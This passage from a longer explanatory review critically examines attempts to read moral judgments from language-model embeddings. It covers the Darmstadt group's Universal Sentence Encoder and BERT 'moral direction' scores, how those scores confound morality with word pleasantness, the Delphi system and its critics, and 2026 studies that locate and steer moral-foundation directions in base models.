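"Eat animal products" had the lowest score of all the phrases, and "be vegetarian" scored almost the same as "kill people". A moral objection to eating animals could explain the first score but not the second. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledged the problem, called rankings of unrelated actions questionable, and suggested training the encoder further on actions that people had labelled with moral scores.

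Rankings of phrases that share a verb are not reliable either. "Torture prisoners" scored higher than "torture", and the researchers asked whether that could be right. The article's abstract gives eating dirt as an example of something one shouldn't do, yet "eat dirt" ranked above "eat bread".

The most revealing failure came from a test in which Schramowski and colleagues added kind words about the victims.

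| Action | Moral score |
|---|---|
| Harm people | −0.058 |
| Harm good people | −0.035 |
| Harm good and nice people | −0.026 |
| Harm good, nice and friendly people | −0.021 |
| Harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people | 0.019 |

The last score would put the action eighth on the article's list of phrases, just ahead of "travel to Finland". Most people think harming someone is no better when the victim is kind, and many think it is worse. The adjectives should have lowered the score or left it unchanged, but each addition raised it.

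The encoder's design is a likely explanation. The simpler version, which Schramowski and colleagues used for their basic tests, starts by averaging the vectors of a sentence's words. In the longest phrase, *harm* appears with seven pleasant adjectives, so it has little effect on the average. But this may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers found only minor differences in moral scores when they repeated the basic tests with the transformer. They also confirmed that the method has trouble with negation, a weakness others had found in language models of the time.

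### Pleasant or right

The adjective test suggests that the scores measure valence, the pleasantness of the words, more than moral approval. The lists of dos and don'ts suggest the same. Among the 50 dos, *sightsee*, *picnic* and *brunch* ranked in the top ten, above *thank* and *comfort*. The don'ts include *suppurate*, which means to discharge pus. *Rot* scored slightly lower than *murder*. The lowest score belongs to *negative*, which is rarely used as a verb but can mean "no".

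The researchers chose the verbs using lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, not specifically moral ones. The pleasant words include *rainbow*, *diploma* and *vacation*, and the unpleasant ones include *cancer*, *poverty* and *accident*. The researchers then checked their dos and don'ts against AFINN, an independent dictionary that rates words for valence from −5 to 5. The 24 dos that appear in AFINN averaged 2.34, and the 19 don'ts averaged −2.37. These averages confirm only that the method separated pleasant verbs from unpleasant ones.

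Cer and colleagues had also shown that the encoder represented pleasantness well. They ran the WEAT on the simpler version before its release and found effect sizes of 1.38 for flowers and insects and 1.44 for instruments and weapons, close to the GloVe figures from 2017. This version's associations with gender and race were mostly much weaker.

Valence is easily mistaken for morality because people rate the two so similarly. Shirai and Watanabe (2024), in *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, asked 1,555 people to rate short episodes on nine-point scales for pleasantness and morality. Across 389 episodes, the ratings correlated at 0.96. They differed for misfortunes that nobody caused, which averaged 3.43 for pleasantness but 4.99 for morality, almost exactly the neutral midpoint. A pure measure of pleasantness would look like an excellent measure of moral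 judgment if it were tested only on kindnesses and crimes. Telling the two apart requires misfortunes and harmless pleasures, which *rot* and *brunch* happened to provide here.

The questions ask what one *should* do, so giving "Should I brunch?" a more favourable answer than "Should I rot?" can be defended as practical advice. On that defence, however, the score covers whatever is desirable, whereas Schramowski and colleagues had said that their method extracts "deontological ethical reasoning", meaning reasoning about which acts are required, permitted or forbidden regardless of their consequences. The score is a difference between two cosines, and calculating it involves no reasoning of that kind.

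Better checks were possible at the time. Xie and colleagues pointed out that *dessert* is pleasant without being a moral matter, and their method tested for moral relevance first. Their moral polarity scores correlated at 0.43 with people's valence ratings of about 12,300 words, and they found a visible match with a 2013 Pew survey in which people in 40 countries judged eight topics, including abortion. The Darmstadt group later ran its own user studies on the PCA-based direction.

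Researchers have since built such controls into their tests. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote sentences whose morality varies independently of their grammar or of the price of an object they mention. The valence question also still applies to current language models. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found that in 14 models the components used for moral verdicts are also used for verdicts on manners and prudence, and on good or bad events that involve no judgment of anyone's conduct.

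### Retraining on news, books and scripture

The researchers hoped to use the method to compare the values of different periods and cultures. TU Darmstadt's *Developing a moral compass from human texts*, a news item on the 2019 paper, called embeddings "a type of microscope" for the moral values in collections of text. In 2020, Schramowski and colleagues retrained the transformer version of the encoder on seven corpora and scored the same actions with each. The religious corpus combined the Bible, the Quran, the Book of Mormon and Buddhist scripture with the constitutions of 193 countries. The ranks below are out of 125 actions, with 1 the most positive.

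| Corpus | Sentences | Highest-ranked action | Lowest-ranked action | Rank of "kill people" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 1987 | 107,000 | Smile to my friend | Eat dirt | 107 |
| News, 1996–1997 | 11.7 million | Become a good parent | Have a gun to kill people (tied) | 123 |
| News, 2008–2009 | 12.1 million | Kill time | Divorce my wife | 84 |
| Religious texts and constitutions | 168,000 | Marry a rich woman | Go to sleep | 67 |
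| Books, 1510–1699 | 1.4 million | Greet my guests | Eat animal products | 75 |
| Books, 1700–1799 | 3.4 million | Divorce a rich wife | Have a gun to hunt animals | 98 |
| Books, 1800–1899 | 231 million | Be a good person | Divorce my spouse | 122 |

Some of the differences seem to reflect real historical change. "Go to church" ranked 11th in the religious texts and constitutions and 27th in the latest news. "Love my parents" ranked 13th in 18th-century books and 70th in the latest news. In the 19th-century books, by far the largest corpus, being a good person and becoming a good parent were at the top, and killing people and divorce were near the bottom.

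Many other results are hard to believe. In the religious texts and constitutions, killing people ranked 67th, close to the middle, although Schramowski and colleagues write that every corpus reflects it as extremely negative. It must have scored above zero, since the lowest score in that corpus was 0.025, for "go to sleep". "Be moral" ranked 121st there. In the books from 1510 to 1699, "torture myself" and "torture my friend" were among the five best actions, and "drink water" was among the five worst. A small corpus may explain some of this, but not all, because "kill people" ranked 39 places higher in the news from 2008 and 2009 than in the slightly smaller corpus of news from 1996 and 1997.

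Schramowski and colleagues also started each retraining from Google's finished encoder, which had already learned from the modern web, and adjusted it to the corpus. A score from the "1510 to 1699" encoder therefore reflects both old books and 21st-century web pages, in unknown proportions. "Travel to United States" ranked 25th in that encoder, even though the country didn't exist in that period.

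Schramowski and colleagues marked the phrases that were missing from each corpus. They counted a phrase as present if the action and its context appeared within two consecutive sentences. Even by this loose standard, four of the five actions ranked highest for the 1987 news, including "smile to my friend" and "help coworkers", were missing from that corpus.

A score can be meaningful even if the phrase is missing from the corpus, because an embedding can place an unfamiliar phrase by its resemblance to familiar ones. But such a score is poor evidence of what the writers of a period thought about an action. In the 1987 news, "divorce my wife" ranked 123rd out of 125, although the researchers found that the word *divorce* never occurs in that corpus. The low rank must have come from the original encoder, or from what the retraining did to other words.

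## The moral direction in BERT, 2019 to 2022

The Darmstadt group first computed moral scores by comparing a question with "yes" and "no" answers, and the scores mostly reflected how pleasant the words were. In December 2019 the group switched to vectors from BERT, a newer network, and looked for a direction from wrong to right, as earlier researchers had done for *he* to *she*. *BERT has a Moral Compass* reported the first results. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, then compared the scores with people's answers and found strong agreement. That agreement may not have come from text alone, because people had chosen the verbs that define the direction and labelled some of the training data.

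### Sentence vectors from BERT

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described BERT, a transformer that Google trained on unlabelled text from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). The training program hides some words in a passage and adjusts the network until it can predict them from the words on both sides. BERT calculates a new vector each time a word appears, so *kill* no longer has the same vector in "kill time" and "kill people".

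BERT produces a vector for each word, and the simplest way to get a vector for a sentence is to average them. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) showed in *Sentence-BERT* that this works badly. They used seven standard tests to check whether cosine similarity between sentence vectors ranked pairs of sentences in the same order as human similarity ratings.

| Sentence vectors | Average correlation with people's ratings |
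|---|---|
| BERT, averaged | 0.55 |
| GloVe, averaged | 0.61 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.71 |
| Sentence-BERT, large version | 0.77 |

Averaged BERT vectors did worse than averaged GloVe vectors, which ignore context altogether. Sentence-BERT, Reimers and Gurevych's solution, continues BERT's training on about a million pairs of sentences. People had labelled each pair as implication, contradiction or neither, as in part of the Universal Sentence Encoder's training data. The program calculates vectors u and v for the two sentences and predicts the label from both vectors and the difference between them:

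prediction = softmax(W × (u, v, |u − v|))

W is a table of weights that the program learns. When a prediction is wrong, the program adjusts both W and BERT. The training took less than 20 minutes, and the averaged vectors from the adjusted network matched people's ratings much better.

### How the direction was found

Schramowski and colleagues started with 64 verbs. About 24 were clearly positive, such as *smile* and *thank*, and 24 clearly negative, such as *murder* and *slander*. The rest were supposed to lie in between, and included *eat* and *travel* but also *steal* and *lie*. The researchers put each verb into the ten questions from their earlier work, such as "Should I lie?", and averaged the ten sentence vectors. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the 64 averages and called the first component, m, the moral direction. A phrase with the vector u gets the score

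score = u · m

They divided every score by the absolute value of the most extreme score, which was for "kill people", so that scores ran from −1 to 1. The method can score any phrase and no longer needs "yes" and "no" answers.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction by applying PCA to the differences between paired words such as *she* and *he*. Verbs such as *steal* have no such partner, so the Darmstadt method applies PCA to the verbs themselves. PCA then finds the property that varies most among the chosen verbs, which may or may not be moral. In the invented vectors below, the first number measures approval and the second measures how physical an action is.

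| Verbs | Vectors | Variation along approval |
|---|---|---|
| smile, thank, harm, slander | (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1), (−3, −1) | 36 of 40, or 90% |
| swing, fry, doubt, wish | (1, 3), (−1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, −3) | 4 of 40, or 10% |

The first component represents approval when PCA is run on the first four verbs, but physicality when it is run on the other four. In the second case, *smile* and *harm* would get the same score. PCA also can't determine which end of the line is good. *BERT has a Moral Compass* reports a raw score of −7.9 for *welcome* and notes that negative numbers mean approval.

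In BERT's vectors, the first component accounted for 25.6% of the variation among the verbs. With Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, the first two components accounted for only 12.1% and 7.9%, so no single direction stood out. BERT's 25.6% is not a majority, although Schramowski and colleagues call it "the majority of variance" while conceding that it could seem low. Their better evidence is that BERT's second and third components had almost no correlation with people's answers to moral questions (0.03 and −0.01).

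### What people answered

This paper, unlike the earlier ones, included people's judgments of the actions. Twenty-nine students in Darmstadt and 234 online participants from ten countries answered yes or no to 117 questions such as "Should I steal money?" Most of the online participants lived in Brazil, India, the United Kingdom, the United States or Canada. An action's human score could range from −1 (everyone said no) to 1 (everyone said yes). BERT's scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and at 0.79 with the online participants'.

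| Action | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Stealing | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
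| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

These scores are far more sensible than the earlier ones, which put "kill people" level with "be vegetarian". But helping old people is barely positive, and eating meat scores the same as stealing and almost the same as eating humans. Among the online participants, 90% said yes to eating meat, which gives a human score of 0.8. *BERT has a Moral Compass* also reports the odd result that travelling to the United States is slightly good and travelling to Germany is bad, and suggests that historical material in Wikipedia may be responsible.

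The correlations of nearly 0.8 come mainly from separating approved actions from condemned ones. The paper lists scores for 26 actions. BERT's scores correlate with the students' at about −0.15 among the ten actions that most students approved of, and at about 0.39 among the fifteen that most rejected. The samples are small and the figures are rounded, but Schramowski and colleagues also acknowledge that scores are hard to predict within the positive and negative groups.

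The studies also included 23 single verbs, most of which were among the 64 that defined the direction. Phrases with added context, such as "kill time", are a fairer test, although this overlap doesn't make the test circular, because PCA never used people's answers.

Schramowski and colleagues report from the student study that context significantly changes people's moral judgments, but their statistical test is little evidence for this. They tested whether the absolute difference between each verb's score alone and its score in context was above zero. Absolute differences can't be negative, so random variation in the answers would also have produced a significant result. The conclusion is still obviously right, since the students accepted killing time and rejected killing people.

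The researchers also had BERT fill in the blank in sentences such as "Helping old people is a ___ behaviour". After they excluded *common* as too general, the most likely words were *dangerous*, *normal* and *good*. For harming animals, they were *social*, *natural* and *human*. The moral judgments calculated from BERT's vectors were therefore clearer than those it produced as words.

### Pairs of statements and a filter for GPT-2

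A harder test used 966 pairs of statements from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues' dataset of everyday moral situations. The statements in a pair differ by only a few words, but one is morally better. In one pair, for example, someone shoots a gun at either a paper target or a person 100 feet away. The moral direction, which involved no training on the dataset, gave the better statement the higher score in 84.2% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

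Pleasant and unpleasant words could explain part of this. Another pair contrasts hiding during a game of hide and seek with hiding from someone who "was mad I had cheated on her", and the words *mad* and *cheated* are enough to identify the worse statement. Pleasantness doesn't separate the pair about the gun, because *person* is no less pleasant than *paper target*. The paper doesn't report how many pairs are of each kind.

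Schramowski and colleagues then used the direction to influence what a different model, OpenAI's text generator GPT-2, wrote. At each step, GPT-2 produces a list of likely next words. The researchers added each candidate to the text so far, scored the result with BERT's moral direction, and deleted candidates that scored below a threshold, always keeping at least five. They tested the method on 100,000 opening phrases, generating ten continuations for each, and used a commercial tool called Perspective to rate the results for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. The table shows how often at least one of the ten continuations was toxic.

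| Method | After toxic openings | After harmless openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, standard settings | 87% | 47% |
| GPT-2, settings used with the filter | 71% | 29% |
| PPLM, an earlier method | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-2 with the moral filter, threshold 0 | 31% | 7% |

The second row is the fair baseline because the researchers also widened the list of candidate words, which alone reduced toxicity. The filter still cut the rate by more than half for toxic openings and by about three quarters for harmless ones.

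This is the first result in this line of work in which a moral score changes what a model does. The score came from BERT, though, and the researchers set the threshold and wrote the rule for applying it, so GPT-2 did not act on its own moral judgment. Perspective measures rudeness, so a polite plan to defraud someone might well pass as non-toxic.

### Whether the verbs supplied the morality

The researchers influenced the direction most through their choice of verbs. To see how much that choice mattered, they repeated the analysis three times with 64 verbs drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in English.

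| Verbs | Variation along the first component | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the researchers | 25.6% | 0.78 |
| Random set 1 | 14.6% | 0.64 |
| Random set 2 | 15.5% | 0.60 |
| Random set 3 | 14.1% | −0.01 |

In the third set, the first component was unrelated to right and wrong, even though the set included *kill*, *suffer* and *confess*. Approval is therefore not always the main difference among common verbs. Two of the three random sets still gave moderate correlations, a surprisingly good result for verbs such as *fry* and *transport*. The question templates may have raised the correlations, because they concern whether each action is allowed, polite or good behaviour.

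However, choosing the verbs can't add information to the vectors. If BERT's vectors contained nothing about approval, a direction built from *thank* and *murder* would not separate killing time from killing people. A non-overlapping set of positive and negative verbs also gave almost the same direction, and its scores correlated at 0.92 with the originals. The choice of verbs determines which property PCA finds, and 64 words are little guidance for scoring any phrase in English.

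The moral direction may reflect general approval more than morality, because its positive and negative verbs come from the earlier study, which selected them using lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. When *BERT has a Moral Compass* recalculated that study's question-and-answer scores with Sentence-BERT, their correlation with the verbs' pleasantness in word2vec rose from 0.73 to 0.88. The paper presents the higher correlation as a sign that the moral score is more accurate, but the score could equally be a more accurate measure of pleasantness.

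There is some evidence that Sentence-BERT's vectors hold more than the pleasantness of individual words. Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020), in *Contextualized moral inference*, trained classifiers to sort 500 descriptions of behaviour into ten categories, which were traits such as honesty and loyalty and their opposites. The classifiers were right 48% of the time on average when they used Sentence-BERT's vectors, and 10% of the time, which is chance, when they used the average of people's ratings of each word's valence, arousal and dominance. The averaged ratings therefore did worse than a classifier that could only tell good behaviour from bad, which would score about 20%.

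The PCA direction may still measure a broad kind of approval. Liga and colleagues took a direction running from unacceptable to acceptable and added it to the internal vectors of their 14 models. Its effect was not specific to moral judgments in any of them.

### What the labelled sentence pairs teach

BERT learned from unlabelled text, but Sentence-BERT also learned from the labelled pairs, which are a second human contribution. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues showed how much the results depend on these pairs. They machine-translated the verbs and questions and repeated the analysis in five languages, using single-language models and two multilingual ones, mBERT and XLM-R, with and without tuning on labelled pairs. The table gives correlations with the answers of the online participants in the Darmstadt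 study.

| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, averaged | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.62 |
| XLM-R, averaged | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Single-language models, averaged | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R, tuned | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Single-language models, tuned | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

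Without tuning, 11 of the 15 correlations lie between −0.30 and 0.12, while all ten correlations after tuning lie between 0.74 and 0.86. The English BERT model in the third row was trained on billions of words, but the method found no useful moral direction in its averaged vectors.

The labels contain no moral judgments. For example, "A woman is feeding a dog" and "A woman is kicking a dog" share most of their words but contradict each other, so the network has to give them clearly different vectors to predict the label. Tuning therefore makes the vectors depend more on what happens in a sentence than on its wording or grammar.

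This could have added moral content. People who write contradictory sentences may often replace a kind act with a cruel one, and the network could learn from many such pairs that kindness and cruelty are opposites. The tuning data for the other four languages were translations of the English pairs, so any such association would have spread to all five languages.

Alternatively, the moral content was already in BERT, and tuning made it easier to read. PCA finds only the largest differences among vectors. If grammar or word frequency causes larger differences than approval does, PCA will miss approval even when the vectors contain it, as with *swing* and *fry* in the invented example. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that in later models, classifiers can read moral categories such as care and sanctity from the vectors, although these are not the main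 ways in which the vectors vary. It also finds several distinct moral directions instead of one.

The second explanation fits the evidence better. Four of the 15 untuned correlations were 0.46 or higher, including 0.70 for the Chinese model, so at least some models had learned the distinction before being tuned on labelled pairs. Averaged BERT vectors also do badly at ordinary sentence similarity, which suggests a general problem with averaging rather than a lack of moral content. The tuning is also very brief compared with BERT's original training.

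A direct test would be to build a direction from known good and bad actions in the untuned vectors and check whether it predicts people's answers about other actions. The correlation of 0.78 reflects both text and a million labelled pairs, and without that test it is unknown how much of it text alone would produce.

### Negation, single words and cultures

The tuned models rely heavily on individual words. Hämmerl and colleagues scored film subtitles in pairs of languages and read the 500 pairs with the largest differences in score for each comparison. Many of the differences were mistakes. "Traitors like you!" got a positive score in English, probably because of "like you", and a negative one in German. XLM-R gave "Pures Gift", German for "pure poison", a score of 0.65, presumably because of the English word *gift*. It scored the German for "I'll strangle you!" at 0.90.

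Negation caused similar problems. When the researchers ran the models on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much people care about values like harm avoidance, fairness and loyalty, they had to remove "not" and "never" and reverse the scores. They also reworded other statements that condemn something bad, because the models' scores reflected the bad thing and not the condemnation. The questionnaire includes "It is better to do good than to do bad" to catch people who aren't paying attention. The models' scores for it ranged from −0.55 to slightly positive. Xie, Hirst and Xu's classifier made a similar error when it labelled holding back snide comments about a team member as unfriendly.

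These failures matter because many moral judgments depend on how words combine. "He refused to take the bribe" and "He took the bribe" use almost the same words. The short phrases in the Darmstadt studies rarely tested this, so correlations near 0.8 probably overstate how well the scores would work on ordinary prose.

The correlations in five languages don't show that the models learned five cultures' values. The human answers came from the Darmstadt group's online study, which did not specifically recruit Arabic or Czech speakers, and its questions weren't designed to reveal cultural differences. No model reproduced the average human pattern on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has survey results for Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China. The models' scores differed between languages, but not in ways that matched the differences between countries.

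Even those differences nearly disappear when a multilingual model is trained, as is common, to give a sentence and its translation nearly the same vector. In one such model, the moral scores in any two of the five languages correlated at 0.96 to 0.98. Hämmerl and colleagues think this similarity is artificial and reflects English. Schramowski and two others who wrote the original study also co-wrote the multilingual paper, so it is not a fully independent replication, although it is more critical of the method than the original.

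### Machines that pass moral judgment

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system that answers moral questions in words. Its creators trained it directly on people's moral judgments, whereas the Darmstadt group looked for judgments in a model trained for other purposes. Much of the training data came from Reddit, including a forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The public soon got Delphi to give racist and sexist answers, and Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that the website added a disclaimer within days. The article also notes that Delphi said it was wasteful to spend $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's children but okay to spend $15 million.

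Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argued that better accuracy would not solve the underlying problem. Delphi's creators called it a model of descriptive ethics, an account of what people believe. Talat and colleagues replied that an answer such as "It's bad" amounts to an instruction to the user, so the system sets norms whatever its creators intend.

They also objected to averaging people's judgments. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the true figure. Averaging can work for an ox because someone can check its weight, but moral questions have no such measurement, and a majority can be wrong. Prejudice against Roma people is the majority view in some parts of Europe, and a model trained on judgments from there could learn it. People can argue with a majority and sometimes persuade it, but they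 can't persuade a stored average, and no particular person is responsible for its answers.

Part of this criticism applies to BERT's moral direction too. Talat and colleagues point out that "should I do my homework?" may be about a person's wishes, goals or duties, and that only the last is a moral question. The Darmstadt participants answered questions of the same form, and when they all said that one should have savings, they were probably giving financial advice. Averaging their answers also hides disagreements, such as the students' even split over eating meat.

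Delphi's creators defended it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) as an improvement on AI systems that are "fundamentally oblivious to human values". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, add that millions of people already use chatbots to help make decisions. This weakens Talat and colleagues' suggestion that developers could avoid the problem by treating AI as a tool with safety features, like a car with seat belts. A chatbot that people ask for advice will influence their moral choices even if nobody designed it to. The widespread use of chatbots doesn't answer the complaint about averages, or show who should decide what the chatbot says.

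Schramowski and colleagues were more careful than Delphi's creators about what their scores meant. They wrote that language models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong" and should not give actual advice. They also said that they were not trying to show that the models understand morality, and that the scores reflect an unknown group of people who wrote the training text. This describes the scores reasonably well as a measurement, but it fits less well with the GPT-2 filter, which deletes words because the resulting text scores too low. Eating meat scores −0.6, so with the threshold at zero the filter would tend to steer GPT-2 away from recommending a steak, although 90% of the online participants saw nothing wrong with eating one.

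## What later language models turned out to contain

The BERT model in which researchers found a moral direction had also been trained on a million labelled sentence pairs, so it was unclear how much of that direction came from the text alone. Base models allow a cleaner test because they are trained only to predict text. By 2026 researchers had found moral categories in the internal vectors of many base models. They had also found stereotypes like those found in word embeddings in 2017 in models trained to avoid prejudice. There is much less evidence that a model's moral judgments govern what it does.

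### Moral categories in base models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five categories of Moral Foundations Theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in seven pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Each pair had a base model and a post-trained version.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer calculates a new vector for every word. Yu and colleagues wrote or collected about 200 one-sentence scenes for each category. A care scene, for example, has a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. A control set described breaches of social convention. At each layer, the researchers took the vector at the end of each sentence and subtracted one average from another:

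direction for care = (mean vector of the care scenes) − (mean vector of the control scenes)

For some tests they subtracted the scenes of the other moral categories instead. They then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by category, which they had not used to build the directions.

In all seven base models, posts labelled with a category scored higher on its direction than the comparison posts, but the difference was usually small. In the median base model, a random post labelled with authority, the easiest category, outscored a random comparison post 61% of the time. For loyalty, the hardest, it was 56%, where guessing would give 50%. Yu and colleagues call the categories "highly separable", which seems too strong. They also reported each result at the layer where labelled posts outscored comparison posts by the most. In the smaller Llama base model, the comparison posts scored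 higher at a third of the layers on average.

The signal is much clearer in more controlled text. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, grammar and topic. Claude, Anthropic's language model, generated the pairs from handwritten examples. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate classifier for each of six categories (the same five plus liberty) on the vectors of small base models from the Allen Institute for AI. Every classifier reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, though each test had only 16 sentences.

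The institute also publishes copies of one model saved during its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could follow the moral content as it appeared. Before training, the classifiers' average accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. It rose to 73% after 1,000 training steps and 97% after 5,000. This is good evidence that the model learned the distinction by predicting text, since it had no other training.

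The classifiers did almost as well at the earliest layer, where the model has done little to combine the meanings of words, so moral vocabulary may be enough to tell the sentences apart. The test therefore doesn't show that the models can handle sentences like "He refused to take the bribe", which the BERT-era scores got wrong.

### What post-training changes

Yu and colleagues found that post-training changed the moral categories but did not create them. The changes differed between model families. In the smaller Llama model, the gap between care posts and comparison posts grew by 0.35 standard deviations, while in the smallest Qwen model, the gaps for all five categories shrank by 0.09 to 0.34 standard deviations.

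The clearest improvement was in Llama's consistency across layers. The share of layers at which a direction ranked posts the wrong way round fell from 33% to 4% in the smaller model and from 25% to 3% in the larger one. Most of the other model families changed less, so training a model to behave well doesn't reliably make moral categories easier to read from its vectors.

### Shifting the directions

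Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. They added a multiple of one direction to a model's internal vector while the model answered a standard questionnaire about moral values. They calculated each answer as the average of the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each rating.

In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, adding more of a direction raised the matching score almost linearly, and subtracting it lowered the score. The largest shift tested was 20% of the internal vector's usual length. The table converts the reported slopes into the change in score that this shift would produce at the layer where it worked best.

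| Model | Base version | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.08 points | 0.28 points |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.03 points | 0.52 points |

These changes are modest on a five-point scale. Post-training had the opposite effect in the Qwen models, making their answers two to four times less responsive. The shifts did little general damage, since accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models checked.

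A direction built from moral scenes might only make a model agree with statements that use similar words. To check this, Yu and colleagues shifted the models from authority towards care and gave them a different questionnaire, on general human values. Psychologists would expect the shift to raise concern for other people's welfare and lower attachment to tradition and conformity. The scores moved as predicted in 64 of 84 cases, against about 42 expected by chance, although the six measures overlap. Answers to a question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 models, and none of the seven predictions held for base Mistral.

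The directions also contain material that isn't moral. Yu and colleagues broke them down with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. Some features near the care direction responded to descriptions of extreme suffering. But a language model labelled another feature as care because it responded to descriptions of low-calorie food. The features labelled as authority included one for polite, expert-sounding explanations and another for job titles such as assistant professor. Human reviewers had checked these labels. Shifting a model towards "authority" may therefore make its text sound more official as well as more respectful of authority.

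### One moral component or several

Yu and colleagues conclude that language models divide morality into several irreducible dimensions. They present this as support for Moral Foundations Theory against the rival view that all moral judgment comes down to perceived harm. Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest a less clean division. The directions for the six categories had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, an angle of about 75 degrees, so they were clearly different but partly overlapped.

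To test whether any six concepts would show this, Reblitz-Richardson built directions in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammatical correctness, tense, number and topic. The average cosine between these non-moral directions was only 0.013. But it rose to 0.53 when every direction was built by comparing sentences with the same neutral set, instead of comparing each sentence with a matched partner.

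The common part could be moral or emotional, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are both more upsetting than their neutral partners. Only one of the six comparison concepts, sentiment, involved feeling, so the comparison can't show whether six different emotional concepts would have shared just as much. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and identifies the missing test, which would use pleasant and unpleasant sentences with no moral content.

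Yu and colleagues checked their scenes for emotional tone with a program that rates text as positive or negative. The moral scenes were not consistently more negative than the control scenes. But the program gave its most positive average, 0.21, to the loyalty scenes, which describe disloyal acts. It evidently rated the words rather than the events they described, so this check doesn't rule out valence as an explanation either. Liga and colleagues also found that moral verdicts share components with verdicts on manners and bad luck, which is another reason for caution.

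Part of the disagreement comes from how the two papers build their directions. Suppose the average vector for each category is a shared moral part m plus a part of its own. Subtracting one moral category from another gives

(m + care) − (m + authority) = care − authority

and the shared part disappears. Yu and colleagues used contrasts like this one to study how the categories relate to each other. Reblitz-Richardson compared moral sentences with neutral ones, which keeps m. The first method is bound to emphasise differences, and finding them doesn't show that a common component is absent.

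The papers also differ on which categories belong together, and neither found the grouping that Moral Foundations Theory proposes. The theory puts care and fairness in one set because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another because they hold groups together.

| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Care and sanctity | Each mostly stands apart | In the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers |
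| Fairness | Closer to authority than to care in 12 of 14 models | No stable grouping with care |
| Loyalty and authority | Close together in all 14 models | Close at the layer shown in most detail |

Reblitz-Richardson's test was too weak to show whether the predicted grouping exists. Six categories can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value would have been 0.10 even if the predicted division had fitted best. The values in the smallest model ran from 0.40 to 0.80, and the predicted division never ranked above fourth. A small tendency towards it could still exist. The grouping also varies between cultures in surveys of people, as Yu and colleagues point out, so its absence doesn't make the models unlike humans.

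Neither map of the categories deserves much confidence, because the directions depend heavily on the sentences used to build them. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt all six directions from 30 published scenes and compared them with the originals. The two versions of the same category had cosines of 0.07 to 0.21, while different categories built from the original sentences by the same method had an average cosine of 0.41. Changing the sentences therefore altered a direction more than changing the category did. With only five scenes per category, some of this is noise, but a disagreement over where sanctity belongs is still unsurprising.

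In the same paper, Reblitz-Richardson makes the bolder claim that models represent moral conflict itself. He built directions for dilemmas, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The directions for the two categories in conflict, here care and authority, accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated categories. Reblitz-Richardson attributes much of the remaining 88% to the conflict, but that share could equally come from writing style, since the dilemmas were brief stories and the single-category sentences were plain statements. He found that style explains why the dilemma and single-category directions formed separate clusters.

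### Osgood's dimensions

General approval is easier to find in language models than any particular moral category. The 2025 study by Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, which scored words on 28 scales such as cruel to kind, also found that three independent dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the models' embeddings. These dimensions closely resembled the three that Osgood had found in people's ratings.

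The overlap between moral and general approval therefore seems to be a property of language, not just a fault in the Darmstadt group's word lists. A direction built from any set of good and bad acts will probably also partly measure beauty and pleasantness.

### Stereotypes in models trained to reject them

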